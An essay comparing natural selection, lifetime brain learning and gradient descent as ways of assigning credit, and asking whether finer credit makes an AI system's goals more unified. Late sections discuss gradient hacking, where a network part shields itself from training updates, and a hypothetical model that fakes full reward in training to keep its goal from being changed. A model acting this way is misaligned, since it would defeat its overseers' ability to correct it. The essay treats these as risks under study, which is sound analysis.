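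Most beneficial mutations disappear, even when their benefit is far above the floor. If the actual population is also 10,000, a mutation with no effect has a 1 in 20,000 chance of spreading to everyone. A mutation that raises fitness by 0.001 per copy has 40 times that chance, but this is still only 0.2%, so the same improvement has to arise again and again before it lasts.

*The Population-Genetic Environment* puts effective population size (Ne) at about 10,000 in some vertebrates and above 100 million in many bacteria. No known species has an Ne above about a billion, so selection cannot act on an advantage smaller than about one in a billion in any species. In populations as large as those of single-celled organisms, ten times as many individuals only about doubles Ne, mainly because of genetic hitchhiking, and so only about halves the smallest advantage selection can act on. People training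 neural networks can reduce the noise in their gradient estimates by choosing a bigger batch.

The floor applies to each mutation separately, so selection can still shape a trait that depends on many genes. Hledík and colleagues simulated 40 organisms with 1,000 genes, each with a good and a bad version. A good version raised fitness by 1%, which is below the noise floor in such a small population. Selection stored 0.088 bits in each gene, which corresponds to an organism having the good version about two-thirds of the time. Across 1,000 genes, an organism would therefore have about 670 good versions, compared with the 500 expected by chance, a difference of more than ten standard deviations.

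### How many bits per generation

Information theory gives another measure of how detailed selection's feedback is. Early estimates of the limit were about one bit per generation. Kimura reached this figure in 1961 by assuming that the population doubles each generation before selection cuts it back. Choosing which half survives is then like answering one yes-or-no question, which gives one bit of information.

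In *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, Worden (2022) defends a similar limit, first published in 1995, on how fast selection can add information to a species' traits. A species in which everyone has blue eyes has one more bit than a species split evenly between blue and brown, because selection has settled one binary choice. If each pair of parents has N offspring on average, the long-term limit is about log₂(N/2) bits per generation, which is one bit for four offspring and two bits for eight. This limit applies to all the species' traits combined.

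Worden expects the brain's share to be less than one bit per generation. The human brain expanded over 2 million years, or 100,000 generations of 20 years each. At that rate, selection could have added less than 100,000 bits, or about 12 kilobytes, to the brain's design. Worden concludes that nearly all of the design information in the human brain was already there in other mammals.

The physicist David MacKay reached a very different result in 1999. In his model, a genome has G positions, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles each generation, and the fitter half survives. With mutation alone, the population gains about one bit per generation. With recombination, it gains on the order of √G bits, which is about 10,000 for a genome of 100 million positions.

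The square root comes from the spread of fitness. If each position is good or bad at random, the number of good positions has a standard deviation of √G/2. Removing the less fit half of the population raises the average by most of one standard deviation. Recombination then shuffles the survivors' genes and restores much of the spread, so the next round of selection can bring a similar gain. Without recombination, descendants of the best genome take over, and further progress requires new mutations.

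Worden objects that fitness is not a sum. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell needs all of its enzymes, so their effects multiply, and one broken enzyme can stop the chain. An organ such as the brain also has many parts that must fit together. When parts are useless alone, this is a serious objection to MacKay's model. Multiplication by itself is less of a problem, because taking logarithms turns a product into a sum. In the simulation with 1,000 genes, each good version multiplied fitness by 1.01, and selection still accumulated information in all of them at once.

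Hledík and colleagues derive a more general bound. They compare the populations that could arise with selection to those that could arise without it, and measure the difference in bits. The information gained in one generation is at most

k · N · C

where N is the population size, k is 1 for asexual and 2 for sexual reproduction, and C is the cost of selection, which measures how unequal the organisms' expected numbers of offspring are. With an effective population size of 10,000 and a modest cost of 0.03, the bound is 600 bits per generation. Over a million generations it reaches 600 million bits, about a tenth of the human genome's capacity. The paper considers such a large gain unlikely in practice, because some selection is strong and therefore inefficient, and changing conditions can reverse earlier gains.

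Kimura and Worden found lower limits because they treated evolution as deterministic, which left out weak selection. Weak selection slightly shifts the odds for a gene and can give up to N bits per unit of cost. Guaranteeing that a single copy of a gene takes over in one generation gives only one bit per unit, because selection has to stop every organism without the gene from breeding.

Mutation also limits how much information selection can maintain, because it keeps damaging that information. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, a blog post, argued that the meaningful part of human DNA must fit into 25 megabytes. Its addendum reports that simulations of sexual populations failed to match the theory. In one simulation, the information a population could support scaled with the inverse square of the mutation rate, so a tenth of the mutation rate allowed a hundred times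 the information. Hledík and colleagues give a formula with the same inverse square for very large populations, so the 25-megabyte figure is not a safe upper limit.

The claim by Yudkowsky and Soares that selection adds only a handful of bits per generation therefore matches the older limits, but the newer bound allows hundreds. Pretraining still supplies far more. At 3 bits per token, one full batch for DeepSeek's largest model contains about 280 million bits. Outcome-reward training is much closer to selection. Each update of DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 512 attempts, which supplied at most 512 bits about success, a little less than the 600 bits in the example for selection. The comparison is rough, since the 512 bits are feedback received and the 600 bits are information stored in a population. But it suggests that training on one reward per attempt loses most of the advantage in bits that gradient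 descent has over selection.

### How close selection comes to a gradient step

The average step of natural selection can point in the same direction as the gradient, even though selection does not use gradients. For example, a genome could be a list of continuous numbers, like the weights of a neural network. If a parent has two offspring, each with tiny random mutations, the fitter one is more likely to become the next parent.

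1. Split each mutation into a part along the fitness gradient and a part at right angles to it. For tiny mutations, only the first part changes fitness.
2. The offspring whose mutation points further uphill is more likely to survive, so the survivor's movement along the gradient is uphill on average.
3. The sideways part has no effect on survival. Because it is equally likely to point either way, it averages to zero.
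4. The average step therefore points straight up the fitness gradient.

This proof assumes that fitness is a fixed function of the genome, that the genome is continuous and has a fixed length, and that mutations are vanishingly small and equally likely in every direction. It also assumes a single lineage rather than a population, and no recombination. A variant of the proof allows both a population and recombination, provided that genes eventually mix throughout the population and it never splits into separate species.

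Real evolution violates all of these assumptions to some degree. DNA consists of discrete letters, and some mutations are more common than others, which biases the average step. Fitness also depends on what other organisms do. A gene that produces more sons is an advantage when males are scarce and a disadvantage when they are plentiful, so selection on it has no fixed direction.

Even when the assumptions hold, the proof shows less than full equivalence. In the model, only the gradient distinguishes one direction from another, so the average step could hardly point anywhere else. Almost any method that tries small random changes and favours the better ones would also follow the gradient on average. Methods with the same average direction can still differ in step size and noise.

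In ordinary gradient descent, doubling the gradient doubles the step. Under selection, the effect of the gradient's size on the step depends on how fitness affects survival. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020) analyses an algorithm that keeps a random mutation whenever it does not raise the loss. For small mutations, the algorithm follows the gradient with added random noise, but the length of its steps hardly depends on the size of the gradient.

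The noise in gradient descent comes from the choice of examples, so it has a pattern. Suppose the two-weight network has reached w1 = 1 and w2 = 2, and half its examples have a target of 3 and half a target of 1. Its output of 2 is the best compromise. An example with target 3 has gradients of −2 for w1 and −1 for w2, and an example with target 1 has gradients of +2 and +1. The noise therefore always moves both weights in the same direction, with w1 moving twice as far as w2.

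Mutations change the two weights independently. They can raise w1 and lower w2 so that the product stays at 2, and selection doesn't prevent this because the output is the same. Over many generations, the weights drift among the pairs that give the same output. The noise of gradient descent has no component in the direction that keeps the product fixed, at least for small steps. If two internal mechanisms produce the same behaviour in training, mutation can cause drift between them, while the noise from examples may not.

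### Populations as gradient steps

A real population contains many genomes at once. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, starts from this fact. The Price equation splits the change in the average value of a trait into two parts. One comes from some organisms leaving more offspring than others, and the other comes from offspring differing from their parents. The first part can be written as

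change in average traits = M · f

where f lists the slope of fitness for each trait, and M is the covariance matrix, which records how much each trait varies and which traits vary together. Gradient descent has the same form, with a fixed step size in place of M.

The covariance matrix also describes hitchhiking. Before recombination, half the population in the earlier example has weights of 0.5 and 2, and half has weights of 0.6 and 1.9. Each weight has a variance of 0.0025. High values of w1 always come with low values of w2, so their covariance is −0.0025. If each unit of loss reduces relative fitness by one unit, the fitness slopes at the original weights are 2 for w1 and 0.5 for w2. The changes in the averages are approximately

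w1: (0.0025 × 2) − (0.0025 × 0.5) = +0.00375
w2: (−0.0025 × 2) + (0.0025 × 0.5) = −0.00375

Selection lowers w2 even though raising it would help. Once recombination has brought the covariance to zero, selection moves both weights in the right direction, raising w1 by 0.005 and w2 by 0.00125. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.0025 would produce exactly the same changes.

If every organism has the same value of w2, its variance is zero and selection cannot change it, however steep the slope, whereas gradient descent can change any weight with a nonzero gradient. *Stability of equilibria in discrete-time modified-gradient systems and the multivariate breeder's equation* (2026) finds that a population settles on a fitness peak only if its genetic variance is small enough, given how sharp the peak is. With more variance it can overshoot, as gradient descent does when its steps are too large.

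Frank adds a term for other systematic changes, b, and a term for noise, ξ, to get a general law, Δθ = Mf + b + ξ. With suitable choices for each term, the law covers natural selection, stochastic gradient descent, Newton's method and Adam, a widely used neural network optimizer. Frank says the law is at first simply a way of dividing change into parts. It makes the structure these methods share visible, but because it fits so many methods, knowing that a method fits it tells us little about how quickly or precisely that method works.

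*Direct From Darwin* (Grimmer, 2026) makes the same complaint and asks which optimizers could simulate evolution. The paper follows an asexual lineage descended from a single organism. After one generation, the descendants differ only through mutation, with a variance of μ² in each gene. Selection then shifts their average by μ² times the gradient of log fitness, so the variance acts as the step size. Another round of mutation adds another μ² of variance, which makes the next shift about twice as large.

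Eventually the lineage spreads too widely to follow as a single point moving over the fitness landscape, so Grimmer follows a random subgroup with less variation. Picking the subgroup at random moves the average a little, and this movement is genetic drift. The variance of the drift must equal the variance from new mutations minus any growth in the subgroup's variance. So if the subgroup's variance stays the same, drift adds the full mutation variance to every gene in every generation.

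With this kind of noise added, stochastic gradient descent faithfully simulates an evolving asexual population. So do several versions of Newton's method, but Adam first needs a change to its momentum, the part that carries over earlier steps. In *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic had already linked stochastic gradient descent, in a limiting case, to an evolutionary algorithm based on population genetics. Grimmer's result assumes that genes are continuous, mutations are equally likely in every direction, and fitness does not depend on which other organisms are common. It also depends on the added noise, which developers leave out when they train a network. Leaving it out makes more difference in larger networks.

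### Noise and cost in large networks

Whitelam (2026), in *Why can genetic algorithms work in high-dimensional search spaces?*, calculates how much the noise slows progress in an algorithm where one parent produces M mutated copies. The best copy replaces the parent unless the parent is better than all of them. For small mutations, the algorithm performs gradient descent with steps whose average length does not depend on the steepness of the slope, plus random noise. In a test on a network with 241 parameters, the average loss over 480 runs closely followed the prediction until the slope became too shallow for the size of the mutations.

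Mutations also move the parameters sideways, at right angles to the gradient, which the average doesn't show. Let σ be the typical size of the mutation in each parameter, and suppose the parent has one copy per generation. Whitelam's equations give an average movement along the gradient of about 0.4σ per generation, however many parameters there are. The sideways movement has a typical length of about σ√(N/2) for N parameters, because each extra parameter adds another possible direction of movement. With a million parameters, that is about 707σ, nearly 1,800 times the useful movement along the gradient. With the 405 billion parameters of Llama 3.1 405B, it is more than a million times the useful movement.

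Useful steps add up, while sideways steps partly cancel. Even so, if the gradient stayed the same, a lineage with N parameters would need about 3N generations before its total progress along the gradient matched its sideways wandering, or about 3 million generations for a million parameters. Averaging many independent runs, which backpropagation doesn't need, would reduce the noise, but Whitelam notes that the number of runs needed to find the average parameters to a given accuracy grows with N.

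Under Whitelam's formula, increasing the brood from one copy to 1,000 per generation yields only about eight times the progress. The best of 1,000 random mutations is more closely aligned with the fitness gradient than a typical one, but nearly all of the change it makes is still perpendicular to the gradient.

The loss itself can fall much faster than these figures suggest, because many sideways movements hardly affect it. Whitelam estimates how many times more steps the algorithm needs than gradient descent for the same progress:

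slowdown ≈ 2π × (sum of all curvatures ÷ largest curvature)

A direction's curvature measures how sharply the loss bends as the parameters move along it. If all directions curve equally, the slowdown is proportional to the number of parameters, and for 405 billion parameters it is a factor of about 2.5 trillion. But neural networks usually have a few sharply curved directions and a great many nearly flat ones. In studies that Whitelam cites, the curvature of the kth sharpest direction falls roughly as 1/kᵃ, with a between about 0.8 and 1.3. For that many parameters, the formula gives a slowdown of about 6,600 when a is 0.8 and about 25 when a is 1.3.

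These figures are estimates of scale. The formula assumes that the loss is shaped like a bowl with fixed curvatures. This may not hold for real networks, and Whitelam presents the formula's application to them as a plausible argument, not a proof. The formula does help explain how evolution strategies have trained networks with a billion parameters. The corresponding number for natural selection is also smaller than the number of connections in a brain, because genes mostly build a brain that then learns.

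Selection can assign credit inaccurately to individual parameters even when it lowers the loss only modestly more slowly than gradient descent. It makes progress in the few directions that strongly affect the score and drifts randomly in the many that hardly do. A rule that matters in one task in a million contributes very little slope or curvature, so its parameters can drift while the overall score improves. Gradient descent also puts only weak pressure on such a rule, but it does not add random mutations to every parameter at every step. Since selection can follow the same slope on average, gradient descent's advantage in structural credit assignment is mainly precision.

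## Learning within a lifetime as the closer comparison

If Steven Byrnes is right that evolution mostly designed a learning algorithm, natural selection may be the wrong process to compare with gradient descent. Experience forms most of a person's particular goals, and no gene specifies an ambition to play the piano. If training a network is more like learning within a lifetime, how coarsely natural selection assigns credit matters less than how a brain assigns it.

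On this view, the nearest thing in AI to natural selection is a search over learning algorithms. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* accepts that developers may run such searches, trying many settings and keeping those that work best. It argues that this doesn't support the evolution analogy, because people still design most of the learning algorithm.

### Two levels of learning

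Quintin Pope sets out the two levels in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). The "sharp left turn" is a predicted sudden leap in AI abilities that existing safety methods would not survive, and people who expect it often cite human evolution as a precedent. Pope describes how learning and selection alternate in most animals:

1. A generation is born with brains that its genes have built.
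2. Each animal learns throughout its life, in a huge number of small steps.
3. The generation dies, and everything its members learned is lost.
4. Some members left more offspring than others, so the next generation has a slightly different mix of genes.

Humans differ at step 3, because culture passes on part of what each generation has learned. Pope assumes that a brain updates twice a second and that a generation lasts 20 years. On those assumptions, one brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time selection takes to adjust the species' genes once. Even at one update per minute, it would make about 10 million.

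Selection favoured brains with built-in rewards for things that usually led to offspring, such as eating and sex. Fitness could not serve as the reward for this learning, because offspring arrive long after most of the actions that led to them, and grandchildren may arrive after the animal has died. Brains therefore learn from much more frequent feedback than selection uses. Machine-learning researchers similarly add intermediate rewards when the real goal gives feedback too rarely, a technique called reward shaping.

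Pope also argues that modern people and their distant ancestors are separate training runs of a similar learning system on different data, since a modern person's brain never trained in the ancestral environment. Pope therefore rejects a common reading on which people behave differently from their ancestors, for instance by using contraception, because evolution trained humans for an environment they no longer live in. If Pope is right, the difference in behavior is not an example of a trained system's goals changing in a new situation, and it is poor evidence about premise 4, that unity gained in training persists outside it.

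Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, objects in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* that this leaves the evolutionary process out of "the system". If only lifetime learning counts, a system's values depend heavily on the details of its data and training conditions. Developers change these with every new model, so Mowshowitz finds the comparison no more comforting than the one with evolution. Pope answers that values have no other source, since developers' intentions affect a model only through its data, learning method and training conditions. Pope also clarifies that the brain's learning process corresponds to training, not to the finished model's reasoning.

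Both sides therefore accept that the details of training shape a system's values. They disagree about how worrying that is, which bears more on alignment than on coherence. To say something about coherence, a comparison with humans has to include both natural selection, which set the rewards, and lifetime learning, which assigned credit for them.

### Training as a counterpart of evolution

Language models can also learn without any change to their parameters. A model can often do a new task correctly after reading a few examples in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Buckman treats in-context learning as the counterpart of human learning, and gradient descent as the counterpart of evolution.

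Buckman argues from several differences between gradient descent and human learning. Pretraining uses several orders of magnitude more text than a person ever sees. People can learn a skill from an explanation or a handful of examples, whereas adding one to a network's parameters takes a large dataset. Training a network on one skill can make it abruptly much worse at another, while human skills fade slowly. Evolution also needs enormous amounts of experience, takes in new information slowly and can lose old abilities, so these differences disappear when Buckman maps gradient descent to evolution instead. Buckman notes a weakness in this mapping, which is that large language models have more parameters than human DNA has room for and are far more capable at the start of a session than a newborn is.

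The same difficulty came up in Patel's 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy*. Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early years, calls pretraining "crappy evolution", meaning a practical substitute that gives a network initial knowledge and abilities. Evolution does this for a zebra, which can run within minutes of birth. Patel objected that DNA is far too small to specify every connection between neurons (synapse). He argued that evolution must therefore have found a learning algorithm, whereas pretraining stores knowledge directly. Karpathy largely agreed, but said that pretraining also builds the internal circuits that make in-context learning possible.

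Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, places the training of language models between evolution and learning within a lifetime in Patel's 2026 interview *Dario Amodei*. Language models start from random parameters, whereas a brain starts with its regions already connected to particular inputs and outputs. Training therefore has to provide some of what evolution gave humans, as well as some of what humans learn.

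| | Counterpart of training | Counterpart of in-context learning |
|---|---|---|
| Pope | Learning within a lifetime | |
| Buckman | Evolution | Learning within a lifetime |
| Amodei | Between evolution and human learning | Between long-term and short-term human learning |

These mappings compare several things at once, including speed, the amount of data and what the learner starts with. The answer is clearer if we compare only credit assignment, where training is much closer to lifetime learning than to selection. Nothing an animal sees or does during its life enters its genes, whereas gradient descent uses the contents of the episode. Even if reading one document counts as the model's "lifetime", pretraining gives feedback on every token of it. In outcome-reward training, the updates also depend on which tokens the model wrote.

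Buckman's mapping matters more if a model forms new goals while it works. Patel estimates that the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 stores about 0.07 bits in its parameters for each token of pretraining, but uses 320 kilobytes of temporary memory for each token in its prompt, about 35 million times as much. An agent on a long task could pick up aims from its instructions, notes and earlier steps. Gradient descent would shape those aims only through the model's general way of learning from context, much as natural selection shapes human ambitions only through the brain.

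### Broadcast signals and local change

Brains learn largely by changing the strength of their synapses. How they determine which synapses to change "remains unknown" (Francioni, Tang and colleagues, 2025, *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*), but neuroscientists have established some components of the process.

Dopamine is a chemical that certain neurons release across wide areas of the brain. Many of these neurons respond to reward-prediction errors, the differences between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. Suppose a monkey gets juice on half of its attempts, so it expects a reward of 0.5. The error is then +0.5 when it gets juice and −0.5 when it doesn't. If a tone reliably announces the juice, the burst of dopamine activity comes at the tone instead, when the monkey's prospects improve. Feedback can therefore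 arrive within a fraction of a second of an informative event, long before the reward.

Dopamine reaches large groups of neurons regardless of what each one contributed. In a 2026 article from MIT, the neuroscientist Mark Harnett calls this kind of learning inefficient because "all the neurons and all the synapses basically get only one signal". Synapses still change by different amounts, because the change also depends on local activity. A simple version of the rule is:

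change in synapse = step size × dopamine signal × recent activity at that synapse

Suppose a mouse presses a lever, happens to twitch a whisker, and then gets juice. The rule strengthens the synapses behind both movements. Over many attempts, the twitch occurs about as often without juice as with it, so its credit averages out, just as the credit for the agent's greeting does in outcome-reward training.

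This averaging becomes slow when many neurons are involved. If n neurons vary independently and contribute equally to the reward, the correlation between any one neuron's activity and the reward is 1/√n. An estimate of that correlation from T attempts has a random error of about 1/√T, so it takes about n attempts just to shrink the error to the size of the correlation. For a million neurons, that is about a million attempts.

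Outcome-reward training also uses a single score, but multiplies it by a complete gradient. The brain's rule multiplies the dopamine signal only by activity at the synapse, which doesn't measure the synapse's effect on behaviour through the neurons downstream. If brains relied only on broadcast signals, their credit assignment would be structurally coarser than that of a language model trained with one reward per attempt.

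### Could brains approximate backpropagation?

In the two-weight network, the gradient for w1 depends on w2. A brain that used exact backpropagation would need to adjust each synapse according to the strengths of later synapses on other cells, and neuroscientists know of no direct way for it to do this. Backpropagation also finishes its forward pass before it starts the backward pass, whereas a brain keeps receiving new input.

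Several proposals avoid these problems by using the shape of pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex. A neuron receives input on branches called dendrites. In a pyramidal neuron, sensory input arrives mostly near the cell body, while feedback from other brain areas arrives mostly on distant branches called apical dendrites, so the two kinds of information could stay separate within one cell. *Towards deep learning with segregated dendrites* (2017) builds a network on this principle, although its learning rule still compares two separate phases. The paper suggests that inhibitory neurons could make the comparison without separate phases, but describes part of this suggestion as speculative.

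*Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* (2025) uses inhibitory neurons to help compute each neuron's error signal. Feedback from higher layers gives each neuron a target, and inhibition from nearby cells is subtracted from it in the dendrite. If the feedback strength is 0.8 and the inhibition strength is 0.6, the neuron's error signal is +0.2, and its active incoming synapses change accordingly. The method adjusts synapses across several layers and improves performance on tasks. These are computer models, so they show only that such mechanisms could work.

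Testing the idea in a living brain is hard because nobody knows which neurons ought to become more active when a person learns the piano. Francioni and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing which neurons would control the task. They connected two groups of four or five neurons in each mouse's cortex to a striped pattern on a screen. Activity in the first group turned the pattern towards a target angle, and activity in the second turned it away. The mouse earned a reward when the pattern reached the target. Six mice learned the task, mainly by reducing activity in the second group.

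The researchers recorded each neuron's activity both near the cell body and in its distant dendrites. They checked whether the dendritic signal was stronger or weaker than expected from the activity near the cell body. When the pattern was moving towards the target, the dendritic signals were relatively strong in the first group and relatively weak in the second. When it was moving away, the reverse was true. A single broadcast signal would have had the same effect on both groups. The difference between the groups appeared in all six mice. When the researchers used light to activate neurons that inhibit the dendrites, the difference disappeared and the mice failed to learn.

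The study, published in Nature in February 2026, is the best evidence so far that the cortex sends different teaching signals to different neurons, but it doesn't show that the brain runs backpropagation. The signals tracked whether the error was growing or shrinking, whereas classical backpropagation uses the error itself. They were also faint. The researchers could use the dendritic signals from just before a trial ended to predict success or failure with 57% accuracy, compared with 50% by guessing. The light made the neurons less active overall, which could have impaired learning in other ways. Francioni and colleagues leave open where the signals come from, and whether they change synapses or only help guide the animal's behaviour at the time.

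The brain therefore assigns credit at a fine temporal granularity, at least for events that immediately change expectations. For distant consequences, such as those of a career choice, useful feedback depends on accurate predictions, as it does for a language model with a value network. The brain's structural granularity is less certain. Dopamine gives large groups of neurons the same signal, but the mouse experiment suggests that some feedback is specific to single neurons. Neither kind of feedback gives every synapse an exact derivative, as backpropagation does for every parameter.

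### Evolving networks to learn

If selection mostly produces good learners, they may perform poorly until they have had time to learn. In 2026, two researchers tested this by combining simulated evolution with gradient descent. In each generation, every network trained briefly, and those that performed best afterwards became the parents. Their offspring inherited the weights the parents had started with, plus random mutations. As in most animals, the offspring did not inherit what their parents had learned.

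The first task was to balance a pole on a moving cart for up to 1,000 time steps. Gradient descent alone produced networks that lasted all 1,000 steps, and so did a genetic algorithm that selected networks for balancing without any learning. After 2,000 generations of the combined method, the networks lasted an average of 5.3 steps before any further training, compared with 6.9 for untrained networks, a difference that was not statistically significant. Even so, when given random positions of the cart and pole, the evolved networks pushed in the same direction as the successful networks more often than expected by chance.

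In the second task, networks learned facts about plants and animals, such as that a canary can fly and sing. After 4,000 generations, the evolved networks still had a high loss before training, but they needed only 148 passes through the data to exceed 99% accuracy, compared with 1,597 for networks that had not evolved. Networks trained by gradient descent or the ordinary genetic algorithm learned to separate plants from animals first and narrower groups later, whereas the evolved networks learned to distinguish all the levels at about the same time.

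With 100 networks per generation and 100 passes of training for each, evolution used 40 million passes to achieve that tenfold gain, which saved about 1,450 passes in each later run. The tasks were small, and the researchers measured the gain in learning speed only on the second. Their simulated genes set the same weights that learning later adjusted, while real genes cannot set individual synapses. The experiment supports the two-level account of learning, but the researchers did not test whether the networks had coherent goals.

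### What human conflict implies for trained networks

Human goals often conflict, as the phone survey by Wenzel and colleagues showed. If lifetime learning is the right comparison, these conflicts persist even though the brain receives feedback many times a day, so frequent feedback alone does not make goals coherent. Premise 2, that finer credit removes harmful conflict, then has to rely mainly on structural granularity.

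When two rules clash, as in the coding assistant, gradient descent computes how much each parameter behind them contributed to the failure. A broadcast signal would weaken whatever was active at the time, including habits unrelated to the clash, so isolating the cause would take many more failures. If human brains rely mostly on broadcast signals, human incoherence is weak evidence about systems trained by gradient descent. If neuron-specific signals are common in the cortex, coarse credit assignment explains less of human conflict, and that conflict is stronger evidence that AI systems could have incoherent goals too.

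Conflict between a person's goals may also come from the rewards themselves. Natural selection set the relative strengths of the rewards for food, safety and company, and some errors in that balance could be too small for selection to correct. If the brain combines these rewards into one total, precise credit assignment could still produce consistent trade-offs between them. But if separate learning systems each follow a different reward, more precise credit assignment would make each system better at pursuing its own reward without resolving the conflict.

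## The argument that finer credit makes goals more unified

Gradient descent adjusts every parameter in a network to reduce the same loss. Developers who want answers to be both correct and polite usually add the two scores together before computing the gradient, so no part of the network has its own reward, whereas parts of the brain may. If two parts work against each other and lower the combined score, training changes both. The best case for premises 2 and 3, that finer credit removes conflict and that conflict lowers the score in training, starts from this shared loss.

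### Parts that interfere with each other

Suppose the main part of a network already gives the correct output of 2, but a second component has an input weight of 0.5 and an output weight of −1. With an input of 1, the component adds the product of its weights, −0.5, to the output. The network's output is then 1.5 and its loss is 0.125.

The gradient is +0.5 for the input weight, −0.25 for the output weight and −0.5 for the main part's value. With a step size of 0.1, the input weight falls to 0.45, the output weight rises to −0.975 and the main part's value rises to 2.05. The component now subtracts 0.44, and the loss is 0.076. This single update weakens the interference by changing both weights, and compensates for what remains by raising the main part's value.

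*Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023) describes the same effect on a larger scale. When one part of a network makes a second part give wrong outputs, gradient descent simultaneously changes the first part's inputs, its internal workings, its connections to the second part, and the second part itself. Under a genetic algorithm, a harmful part can survive alongside a helpful one, as the harmful mutation to w2 did.

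But gradient descent can remove the loss that a conflict causes without removing the conflict. If training in the example continues in small steps until the loss is zero, the main part's value settles at about 2.24 and the component still subtracts about 0.24. Nearly half of the interference remains, and the main part cancels it out.

The main part can make up for the interference only because the component is active in every example. If the component were active in only half of them, the main part would have to output 2 when the component was inactive, and it could not also correct for the interference when the component was active. The loss would then reach zero only when the component contributed nothing, and training would push its input weight down to zero. Finer credit therefore removes a conflict more completely when the training situations vary.

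Some conflicts can be resolved only by changing several parts together. *Gradient descent is not just more efficient genetic algorithms* describes a hypothetical network with two identical copies of a module. The output becomes useless if the copies differ. A random mutation almost always changes only one copy, so it ruins the output even when changing both would help.

In a milder version, each copy holds the value 1, the output is their average, and the target is 2. The loss also includes a penalty of ten times the squared difference between the copies. Raising one copy by 0.1 increases the loss from 0.5 to 0.55. The gradient is −0.5 for each copy, so gradient descent raises both by the same amount and incurs no penalty. A mutation that raises only one copy would help only if it were smaller than about 0.05, and a larger penalty would lower that limit.

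A comment on *Why mesa-optimization is less likely under gradient descent* draws the wider conclusion that gradient descent, because it changes many weights at once, could build mechanisms that become useful only when several pieces are in place. A unified way of weighing time against risk, which would replace the coding assistant's two rules, might be such a mechanism. Another comment objects that gradient descent also needs each update to be beneficial. The two-weight network supports this objection. If both weights are 0, raising them together would improve the output, but the gradient for each is 0 because changing one has no effect while the other is 0. Gradient descent can coordinate many changes only when the loss already decreases in that direction.

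### Whether a hostile part could survive

AI safety researchers have considered a hypothetical, extreme form of internal conflict called gradient hacking, in which a part of the network with its own goal would influence the training updates to preserve itself. *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* argues that this is probably impossible under ideal gradient descent on a fixed set of data. Every parameter that affects the output gets its own correction, so the part could not shield itself. The correction also depends only on the current slope of the loss, so the part would not be protected by having been useful earlier in training, or by an arrangement that made its removal damaging.

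The essay concedes that a harmful part could last for a whole training run where the loss is almost flat, although optimizers that adjust for flatness would remove it sooner. Its argument also does not extend to reinforcement learning, where a model's actions affect the data it trains on next.

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose make a related claim in their essay "AI is easy to control", which Steven Byrnes quotes in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*. They argue that gradient descent would dismantle the circuitry behind a secret murder plot and reuse it for something that improves performance. This is a strong defence of premise 3, because even a hidden conflict would take up parameters that could otherwise improve performance.

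Gradient descent can reuse those parameters if the circuit they form is active during training, but it does not correct a circuit that is always inactive. Suppose w1 is 0.5 and w2 is 0 in the two-weight network, so that the network computes an intermediate value of 0.5 but does not use it. The gradient is 0 for w1 but −1 for w2, so the first update connects the intermediate value to the output, and later updates can change w1 too. If the input is always 0 in training, however, both gradients are 0 and neither weight changes.

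Byrnes replies that a person can keep a secret desire for years without acting on it, and that millions of other thoughts in that time do not overwrite it. He tentatively suggests that this is because the brain edits desires mainly by temporal-difference learning, which is much cruder than gradient descent. If so, the persistence of human desires supports premise 2, because conflict lasts where credit is coarse. But a desire that never affects behaviour may also never affect reward, and in that case exact gradients would not remove it either.

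In *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, Pope explains the argument that an optimizer with access to a system's internals (white-box) controls the system better than one that can only try changes and observe the results (black-box). The argument doesn't require anyone to understand the network.

Pope and Belrose are writing about alignment, and they conclude that people can control AI systems. On coherence, their argument supports the narrower claim that training tends to remove parts that lower the score. The goal that remains could still be the wrong one. A capable model that knew it was in training might earn full reward whatever its final goal was, to avoid the parameter changes that a low reward would cause. The loss would then put no pressure on the content of that goal, so the model could be highly unified and still badly misaligned.

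### Conflict too small for selection to remove

Parts of an organism can gain at the expense of the whole. In *Genes did misalignment first*, the evolutionary biologist Holly Elmore describes the t haplotype, a block of genes in mice that poisons sperm that don't carry it. Sperm with the block swim badly, but the block spreads anyway because it kills their competitors. Most genes can't eliminate competitors this way. Each version of a gene gets into half of an animal's eggs or sperm, alongside an unpredictable mix of other genes, so it does best in the long run by helping to build a healthy animal.

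*Fruit of Preterition*, a 2026 essay, develops a general theory of such conflicts called coalitional Darwinism. Separate replicators (things that copy themselves, such as genes or cells) can become so dependent on one another that they reproduce only as a unit. This requires the group to keep outsiders from exploiting it, suppress members that gain at the others' expense, and limit internal competition. The essay calls the members subagents, although their "actions" are mutations, not choices.

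Suppression is never complete, because selection on the whole organism has a noise floor. Suppose a mutation gives one part an advantage of s and costs the organism r × s. According to the essay, the mutation can spread and persist when

1/N_parts ≤ s ≤ 1/(r × N_organisms)

where the two Ns are the effective population sizes of the parts and of the organisms. Below the lower limit, the advantage is too small for selection among the parts to favour it. Above the upper limit, the harm is large enough for selection among organisms to remove it.

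With a million parts, 10,000 organisms and r = 1, the mutation can persist if s is between 0.000001 and 0.0001. With a million organisms, the upper limit drops to 0.000001, the same as the lower limit, so no range remains. If the organism loses only a hundredth of what the part gains, the upper limit for 10,000 organisms rises to 0.01. A part with a veto over the whole organism therefore needs much stricter control than one of many interchangeable copies.

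The essay defines incoherence as lasting harm to an organism from conflict among its parts. Goal coherence is a different property, since the t haplotype can damage a mouse's sperm without making the mouse's choices inconsistent. The theory can explain conflicting desires only if some of the unresolved conflict also affects how the brain chooses, for instance through small errors in the balance between its built-in rewards.

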